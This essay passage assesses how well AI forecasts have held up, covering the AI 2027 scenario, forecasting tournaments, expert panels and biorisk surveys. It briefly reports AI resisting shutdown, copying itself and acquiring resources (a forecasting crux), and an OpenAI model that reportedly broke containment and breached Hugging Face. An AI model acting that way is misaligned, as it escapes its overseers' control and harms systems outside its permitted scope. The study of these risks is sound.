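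If the length of tasks AI can complete first doubles in six months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60 months. AI would then complete tasks of unlimited length within five years, whether it started with tasks of one minute or one day. Progress may accelerate, but a modeller who chooses such a curve has assumed much of the conclusion.

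The project's own forecasters also disagreed. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timeline forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the project relied more on storytelling than on forecasting. Because detail strongly affects judgment, readers have good reason to separate the story's persuasiveness from the evidence for it.

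The AI Futures Project later replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for that milestone then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April. In August, his median moved to November 2027, while Lifland's was January 2030. The story's good grades don't show which model was right, because a story can match events even if its model is wrong about their causes.

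### How much one good scenario can prove

The scenario was a modal path, meaning the authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for superintelligence, though not more likely than all the later years combined. For example, someone who gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the rest later or never, has a mode of 2027 and a median of 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's own median had moved to 2028 by publication. Some newspapers later compared the old mode with new medians, which exaggerated how far the authors had changed their minds, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

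If the authors expected the milestones to arrive somewhat later than in the story, the graded pace of below 100% is roughly what they should have expected. If 2027 passes without the events in the story, that would not refute them either, though it should lower confidence in their judgment.

Another difficulty is that people single out successful scenarios after the fact. If 50 groups publish scenarios and each has a 5% chance of looking good by luck, there is a 92% chance that at least one will, and readers will remember that one. Kokotajlo became known partly through a 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Astral Codex Ten describes as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the following years. Its success could have been luck that people noticed afterwards. *AI 2027* is a fairer test because it had a large audience before anyone knew how it would turn out.

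AI 2027's record so far is still close to a single observation. Faster or slower AI progress affects benchmarks, revenue and investment together, so 15 predictions don't provide 15 independent checks. The early part of the scenario also fits many other futures, and someone who expected the same growth through 2026 and then a plateau would have received much the same grade. The results so far are good evidence that AI 2027 rested on a better understanding of near-term AI progress than forecasts of a stall did, but much weaker evidence about whether leading AI companies will lose control of their systems.

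### Role-played AI crises

Some organisers have people act out a scenario instead of reading it. Players take the roles of ministers, company heads or military advisers, and a facilitator tells them what follows from their decisions. Someone playing a company head may find a promised pause in AI development less attractive once a rival announces a breakthrough. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario drew on such war games, offers its own tabletop exercise on its *About Us* page.

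*Intelligence Rising* is a longer-running AI role-play. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described lessons drawn from facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Races between developers destabilised the simulated world, and players often reached international agreements but then found them hard to keep. The researchers believed that the game had exposed players to the complexities of governing AI.

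These observations can give planners ideas, such as checking who would have the authority to order a shutdown, but they aren't estimates of how often real races would end badly. If a game rewards the first team to build a powerful system, races will be common whoever plays, and any mistake in the rules will affect all 43 runs. Players also know that nobody will die if they gamble.

Participants' reports that an exercise changed their thinking may be accurate, but an exciting exercise can feel instructive without improving anyone's plans or forecasts. An organiser could test for improvement by randomly assigning half of the participants to play first while the others read a briefing on the same material. Both groups would then forecast a few dozen AI events due within the year and write an emergency plan, which independent judges would score without knowing who had played.

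## AI forecasts checked against what happened

*AI 2027* is one story by a small team, so even a perfect record would be little evidence of how well groups forecast AI in general. Since 2022, researchers have collected numerical forecasts about AI from hundreds of experts and skilled forecasters, and many of the deadlines have passed. These forecasts resemble an AI risk panel's work more than almanac questions or company earnings do, but they are less useful for choosing between methods because most organisers asked different kinds of people the same questions in the same way.

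### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast near-term events and threats to humanity up to 2100. According to Bridget Williams, who co-wrote the institute's account of the biology questions, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. The organisers looked for experts partly at organisations that work on existential risk, so the experts were probably more worried about it than their colleagues elsewhere.

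Participants went through four stages, which the institute's research director, Ezra Karger, described in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Everyone first forecast alone. They then revised their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts worked together. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants gave reasons for their forecasts at every stage and wrote more than five million words in all.

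*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030. The organisers also offered prizes for predicting what other participants would say, much as in reciprocal scoring, and bonuses for persuasive reasons.

This is close to the procedure that theory recommends, in which people make private estimates first and give reasons throughout. But everyone went through the same stages in the same order, and no group kept forecasting alone, so we can't tell whether a change in accuracy came from the discussion or from having months to think. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports that neither side materially changed the other's views.

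Taking part was hard work. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. A participant recalls spending about 90 minutes on one early forecast and says feedback usually took more than a week, by which time the details were no longer fresh. The experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject, which is another reason not to treat them as typical.

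### The first 38 results

By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. AI had advanced much faster than most participants expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
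| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four outcomes, but these are not four separate pieces of evidence. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 500 under the experts' probabilities and about 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters', which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If a single cause, such as faster progress in language models, made all four happen together, the chances would be 8.6% and 2.3%, and the experts' advantage would be less than 4 to 1. The actual advantage is probably closer to the second figure, since all four outcomes depended on much the same technology.

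Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology and overestimated its progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 320,000 tonnes that year, and experts expected 600,000. The machines removed 10,000 tonnes.

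In each of these cases the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. An organiser choosing between superforecasters and experts in 2022 would have needed to know whether the question concerned a technology that was about to advance faster.

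Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and such algorithms are hard to beat on those questions.

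Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. If individual scores followed a bell curve, the median would have been more accurate than about 84% of participants. There is weak evidence that it was more accurate than assuming no change, but no evidence that it was more accurate than extending the trend. The tournament therefore supports combining people's forecasts. Organisers also have good reason to show a trend line beside the panel's median and ask the panel to explain any difference.

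The results also did not settle whose views on extinction deserve more trust. The institute compared people's short-run accuracy with their estimates of various long-term risks and found correlations close to zero, so there is no sign so far that accurate near-term forecasters share one view of the long term. With at most 169 people, the margin of error on such a correlation is about plus or minus 0.15, so a weak link could exist. The 38 questions covered carbon capture and nuclear weapons as well as AI, and skill at forecasting the other topics may have little to do with judging AI.

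More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### AI enthusiasts forecast 2025

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed people on how far AI would advance by the end of the year. The 421 respondents came mostly through posts on X and a newsletter. According to Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the results, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

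These were people whom a sceptic would expect to exaggerate. Their median forecasts were good on benchmarks and too low on revenue:

| Measure | Reference figure | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
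| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The enthusiasts' better results don't show that they are better than superforecasters at forecasting AI, because the enthusiasts looked one year ahead and the tournament's participants looked nearly three. The enthusiasts also answered after ChatGPT and the first reasoning models had appeared. Within the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did slightly worse than those who expected them later, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

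Few respondents explained their answers, but the explanations they gave suggest why forecasts missed. On Cybench, some argued that the test was hard but didn't extrapolate from the recent trend in scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. On RE-Bench, some respondents forecast average scores above 1.82, which is about the highest possible score by Epoch AI's calculation. They might have caught that error if respondents had even briefly shared their reasoning with each other.

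A low starting figure accounts for about 40% of the error in the revenue forecast. The organisers gave respondents a figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, or 3.4 times the figure respondents saw. The same growth from the correct figure would have given $21.8 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, as revenue rose nearly fivefold in a year.

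The organisers also asked about risk, using the levels that OpenAI assigned to its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance of the same rise for model autonomy, and a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three levels rose. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, about the same as saying 50% each time, although three questions are far too few to judge anyone's accuracy. Nobody could score the forecast for a fourth category, persuasion, because OpenAI dropped the category before the end of the year. Any question that relies on a company's own risk scale has this weakness, because the company can change the scale.

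### A panel that answers every month

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a longer project, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025), that uses monthly surveys to track what experts, superforecasters and the public believe about AI. In the second survey, reported in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public responded. The experts were a broader group than the tournament's and included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at think tanks.

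The panel's first checkable forecasts about AI capabilities were too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

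The panel's forecast was wrong, but by less than the percentages suggest. A commenter on the same post points out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's 33% means five correct answers. When the panel answered, each of the four leading models had solved one problem, but not all the same one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two problems to what AI could already do. Since the question resolves on the best score by any model, a lucky run can raise the answer but an unlucky one can't lower it. Forecasters should allow for this when a test is small and the number of models is growing.

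A second set of forecasts looked too low even sooner. METR measures how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before AI's success rate drops below 80%. On 20 April 2026, when the panel began answering, the figure was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed and with more than seven months of the year left, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

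Forecasts of AI's commercial use were too low as well. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, reports that most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of that year, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

Todd's own panel forecasts were higher than most but still too low on benchmarks. His estimate for FrontierMath was 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but AI reached 94% by September 2026. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of benchmark scores as rising by a steady number of points, when low scores tend to multiply. A rise from 5% to 10% in six months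 fits both patterns, but a year later the score would be 40% if it kept doubling every six months and only 20% if it kept gaining five points.

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated recent AI progress, except the leaders of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. He estimates that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months. His review is useful because it includes his own mistakes, but he chose which forecasts to discuss, so they aren't a random sample.

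Panellists changed their minds over time. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public. In spring 2026 the median superforecaster also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did, although superforecasters had been the group most sceptical of AI in 2022. Good forecasters should update this way after a run of surprises in one direction, but that doesn't show that the new forecasts are right.

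### Thirty years early

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey that included a question about when AI would solve a famous open problem of the kind for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers its Millennium Prizes. Todd gives their median answer as about 2054.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium problems, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). In October, Todd had already said the researchers'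 forecast was wrong, because of OpenAI's work on another Millennium problem, the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

About half of events should come before their median forecast dates if the forecasts are well calibrated, so an early arrival doesn't by itself discredit a forecast. The median also doesn't show how much probability the researchers put on the first two years. Someone with a median of 30 years who thought the solution had the same chance of arriving each year, if it hadn't already, would have given it roughly a 4.5% chance of arriving within two. Someone who expected AI to need decades of groundwork first would have given it much less. The typical researcher was therefore badly surprised, though probably not certain of a long wait.

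Pooling forecasts couldn't have corrected this one. More than a thousand people took part, but if they all assumed that original mathematics was a separate and much harder step than solving set problems, their errors were correlated and the last nine hundred people added almost nothing. Todd gave a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027, partly because he also expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries.

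### A virology test and a laboratory trial

Two groups of forecasts were about whether language models could help someone cause an epidemic, which relates more directly to risk than benchmarks and theorems do.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. It asked when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that come up in virus experiments. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent expected this after 2030. When the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

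The median expert in the same group put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI passed the virology test. Anyone who held both views could have given AI at most a 20% chance of passing in time, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* also reports that the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, falling back to 0.4% with safeguards on AI models and compulsory checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

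Going by what the experts had said, the passed test should have raised their estimate fivefold, but a later survey suggests that it may not have. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028, and the median answer was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the samples differed and the second question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that people will revise their estimates as much as they said they would. An organiser could check by asking the same panellists again once a condition has come true.

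Parry and colleagues focused mainly on a different forecast, about a randomised trial run by the nonprofit Active Site. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use several AI models from summer 2025, some with biosecurity safeguards removed. Before the results were in, the 77 respondents predicted what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

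| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Here the forecasters expected too much of AI. The percentages correspond to only about five successes without AI and four with it, so chance could have affected the results. If the true success rate without AI were 12%, as the median respondent expected, five or fewer successes would occur about 9% of the time. If the true rate with AI were 27%, four or fewer would occur less than once in a million trials. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, this would happen only about 0.4% of the time. The respondents may therefore have been roughly right about novices without AI, but they were clearly wrong about novices with it.

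Superforecasters predicted both success rates most accurately. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, although their order stayed the same in more than three-quarters of random resamples. The virologists were the least accurate, perhaps because people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it was to learn. But they were arguably nearer the truth about how much AI would help compared with the internet alone. Their forecasts implied that AI would raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters' forecasts implied that AI would double it.

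The trial doesn't contradict the virology test. Answering a question about a failed experiment is different from keeping cells alive for weeks, and a beginner may not know which question to ask. The trial is harder to reconcile with one of the AI Digest results. Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI's biological and chemical risk level would rise to high, which Epoch AI counts as an underestimate. That level requires either novel threats or meaningful help to people with basic training. OpenAI reached the classification through its own assessment, whereas Active Site counted people who finished the work. Forecasts can be too low by one measure and too high by the other, which is a good reason to specify the measure before asking for a probability.

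### Agreement after the results

Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told respondents the results of the trial, showed them each other's forecasts and asked again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the spread between respondents narrowed notably.

The new trial results should have brought respondents' forecasts closer together, particularly the forecasts of those who had expected AI to help novices a great deal. But respondents saw the results and the other forecasts together, so the narrower spread could reflect learning from the results, herding toward the other forecasts, or both. Showing a random half of respondents only the trial results would have separated the two effects.

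The middle half of respondents expected between 6% and 7.5% of the AI-assisted group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026. Even if the true success rate were known, chance would typically move the result by about three percentage points in a group of about 77 novices. The models would also be a year newer, which adds uncertainty. Each respondent may have privately allowed for all this, because the range measures only how much respondents disagreed with each other. But a minister who saw only "6% to 7.5%" could easily mistake it for the range of likely results and be far too confident.

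The 15 respondents who predicted the trial most accurately, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, did not differ much from the others on the risk of an outbreak. Their median estimate was 0.18% before the results and 0.10% afterwards. As in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on resolved questions did little to settle how large the risk is.

### Different people, mostly the same method

These records are little help in choosing between a Delphi, a market and a workshop. Only the 2022 tournament compared ways of producing a forecast, and it compared individuals' forecasts with their median and with simple algorithms. It did not compare different kinds of group discussion.

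| Forecasts | People compared | Methods compared |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | Superforecasters, experts, public | Individuals, their median, no change, trend extrapolation |
| AI Digest survey | Respondents with earlier and later timelines | None |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | Experts, superforecasters, public | None |
| Virology test survey | Experts, generalist forecasters | None |
| Laboratory trial survey | Superforecasters, biosecurity experts, virologists | None (before and after, without a control group) |

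Neither experts nor superforecasters were consistently more accurate. Experts beat superforecasters on AI benchmarks in 2022, superforecasters probably beat experts on the laboratory trial, and neither group had a clear lead over the tournament's 38 questions. The institute could easily add a comparison of methods to the monthly panel by randomly assigning a few dozen panellists to see each other's reasons before answering, while the rest answer alone. Benchmark questions resolve within months, so it could have a first result in a year.

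### The direction of the errors

Forecasters, from cautious generalists to AI researchers, mostly underestimated what AI systems could do. This was true for the tournament's four AI outcomes, the monthly panel's benchmark forecasts, the virology test and the Millennium problem. The AI Digest's respondents were a partial exception, with forecasts that were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on SWE-bench Verified.

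Forecasters overestimated what AI would enable people to do in the laboratory trial, but underestimated how fast AI revenue and the use of AI at work would grow. A company can sign up customers as soon as a model is useful for something, whereas a novice growing a virus has to get every step right and may still fail even with a model's help on most of them. AI's effects on total output and employment have so far been small, as Todd and most other forecasters predicted.

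Raising capability forecasts somewhat is sensible for panelists who still use the slower trend from before 2024. But the many underestimates may reflect one surprise that many people shared, and panelists who have already adjusted for it could overshoot by raising their forecasts further. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate once he had fixed his two mistakes at the end of 2025.

Underestimating the chance that a dangerous capability arrives makes a forecast of catastrophic risk too low, while overestimating the chance that it then causes a disaster makes the forecast too high. Suppose a panel gives the capability a 20% chance of arriving by 2028 and a 5% chance of causing a disaster if it does, for a risk of 1%. If the capability is twice as likely to arrive as the panel thinks but half as likely to lead to disaster, the risk is still 1%. The risk is 2% if the panel made only the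 first error and 0.5% if it made only the second. There are many benchmark results but only one good trial of practical help to novices, so the panel knows much more about the first error than about the second.

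## Group deliberation on AI catastrophe, where the answer is not yet known

A forecast of AI catastrophe depends on both of those judgments, and nobody can yet check it against an outcome. Researchers who run group discussions of it can only measure whether participants' estimates change, and ask why. In the two projects that aimed to get participants to persuade each other, the estimates hardly changed.

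### Four months of argument

In the 2022 tournament, the median forecasts of superforecasters and experts remained far apart after four months of discussion, despite the bonuses for persuasive reasons:

| Probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

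People who treat each other's opinions as evidence should move closer together. An expert who puts the risk at 3% and meets dozens of careful forecasters who put it at 0.38% needs some reason to think they are all missing something to justify staying at 3%. Karger and colleagues find the lack of movement less puzzling if people mostly look for support for what they already believe, and do so more when no result will soon show whether they were wrong. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

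That evidence fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Someone would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100 if they thought AI becomes dangerous only once it is far more capable than people. Misjudging other people's forecasts is harder to explain that way, but people may do it because they assume others think as they do.

Critics offered the simpler explanation that the two sides never properly engaged. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes a participant who said that comments and chat messages fell off as the tournament went on. Another participant had spent so much time among people worried about AI that they were unprepared to explain why they thought AI was underhyped.

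### Eight weeks with the other side

The Forecasting Research Institute tested that explanation with an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. In this format, people who disagree have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and 11 concerned participants, whom it expected to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the concerned participants.

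The participants argued on a forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side. Moderators ran about 35 of these one-hour calls. Most of the sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk specialists. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
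|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median forecast, start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast, end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean forecast, start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean forecast, end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range, end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, but the discussion did not cause all of that change. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to respond. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three cited the government response, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover, and one gave no reason. Some sceptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them, so their median rose while their mean fell. There was no comparison group that made forecasts over the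 same two months without talking, so the effect of the discussion remains unknown.

Lack of engagement is now a much weaker explanation for the disagreement. In a final survey, each side gave the best arguments for both positions, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that the summaries matched well. A stricter test would have asked sceptics to read unsigned summaries of the sceptical case and guess which ones the concerned group had written. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics, and some people in the project thought the other group misunderstood them.

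### Finding and valuing a crux

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of these into forecasting questions and asked participants to spend ten minutes on each, and about an hour on each of the best four.

For each crux, a participant estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the forecast that the participant should hold if it didn't happen. In one of their illustrations, a concerned person starts at 25%, gives some event a 20% chance, and would drop to 6.2% if it happened. If it doesn't happen, the forecast has to rise to

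(25% − 0.2 × 6.2%) / 0.8 = 29.7%.

Learning the answer would change this person's forecast by 7.5 points on average. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that such a question has 5% to 10% of the value of asking an oracle whether the catastrophe will happen. At least half the participants in each group had a crux at least that valuable.

When sceptics expect their forecasts to change only a little, that isn't a sign of a closed mind. Someone who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to ever moving above 1%, because the average of their possible future forecasts, weighted by probability, has to equal today's forecast.

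A crux that matters to both sides may not bring them together. If two people agree on how likely an event is, they should expect the gap between them to stay at least as wide on average, for the same reason. Convergence is most likely when they disagree about how likely the event is. Suppose a concerned forecaster who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% thinks a dangerous capability is 80% likely to appear by 2030, and would move to 30% if it did and 5% if it didn't. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% thinks the capability is 10% likely to appear, and would move to 5.5% if it did and 0.5% if it didn't. The gap between them, now 24 points, would grow to 24.5 if the capability appeared and shrink to 4.5 if it didn't.

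The real cruxes were much weaker than this. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%. A demonstration would worry the sceptics, whom theoretical arguments had not persuaded, and several more years without one would reassure the concerned group.

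Apart from that question, the two groups' best cruxes mostly differed. The concerned group's were about whether researchers could make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability were poor cruxes for both groups. A panel that mostly forecasts benchmark results may therefore learn a lot about its members' accuracy but do little to settle their disagreement about catastrophe.

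Another strong crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests new evidence. Learning this way is sensible, but it can start a cascade if the colleague was only following someone else.

Better cruxes may exist that nobody thought of. The same words can also suggest different events to different people. A worried person asked to imagine an AI that resists being shut down may picture one that defeats a government, while a sceptic may picture a program that only technically meets the definition. Real events can remove some of that ambiguity. In July 2026, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) mentioned that an OpenAI model had broken containment the week before and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. That is less than the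 METR question requires, but the institute could ask the same sceptics whether it changed their views.

### What the disagreement rested on

The two groups agreed on more than their headline forecasts suggest:

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
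| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes human life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Both groups expected very capable AI this century. They disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people at everything, how often its goals would be dangerous, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their near-agreement about the next 1,000 years suggests that timing explains much of the disagreement, but the 1,000-year question also covered more outcomes, so the longer horizon can't explain all of the near-agreement.

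Moderate differences in the probability assigned to each of several steps can multiply into a huge difference in the final estimate. If catastrophe required five steps, the concerned group's 20% would correspond to about 72% for each step and the sceptics' 0.12% to about 26%. The sceptics argued that many things would all have to go wrong, and one concerned participant answered that survival also requires many things to go right. Both claims can be true, and someone who multiplies the probabilities on only one of these lists will probably underestimate that outcome.

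The two groups based these estimates on different starting points. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group began from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. Neither comparison is obviously right for a technology without precedent, and no event before 2030 is likely to show which is better. That would help explain why eight weeks of discussion, much of it about near-term evidence, changed so little.

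### A Delphi with 272 experts

A Delphi can include many more people, but they have much less contact with each other. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three monthly rounds starting in September 2025, and 214 completed all three. Experts assessed only the risks they said they knew about, from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic. As feedback, they saw histograms of the panel's answers, an AI-written summary of people's reasons, and the anonymous comments.

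If organisations add no further safeguards against AI, the panel's average estimate of the probability of catastrophe is at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimates are 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, both fall to 12%, and every risk stays at 5% or more.

These are averages, and none of the supplement's 14 files is devoted to how much answers changed between rounds. Readers therefore can't tell from these results whether the exchange taught the experts anything, made them copy each other or left their views unchanged. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could check this if the files include each round's answers. The supplement's example of feedback on severity comes only from the third round, so experts may have had just one chance to revise those estimates.

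The survey also made it easy for experts to leave their answers unchanged. To save time, the organisers filled in each person's earlier answers in later rounds. The average expert claimed knowledge of about eight risks, which meant 16 probability distributions and 224 ratings of who was vulnerable or responsible. If one expert carefully considered the others' reasons and kept the same answers, and another just clicked through, their responses would look the same. The organisers could have left a random fifth of the answers blank in later rounds to see whether people gave the same answers without the earlier ones filled in.

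The AI-written summaries may have had the opposite effect. The example in the supplement, on AI that pursues its own goals, describes comments on whether practical safeguards would work as mostly sceptical. A busy panellist could take that as the majority view without reading the 12 comments underneath.

For vulnerability and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues report more consensus on extreme ratings than on moderate ones. Their definition of consensus partly explains this. It required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to equal it (the supplement says 50%). When the median is 5 on a five-point scale, at least half the answers must be 5, so the panel has already nearly met the second condition. But the median can be 3 even when fewer than half the answers are 3.

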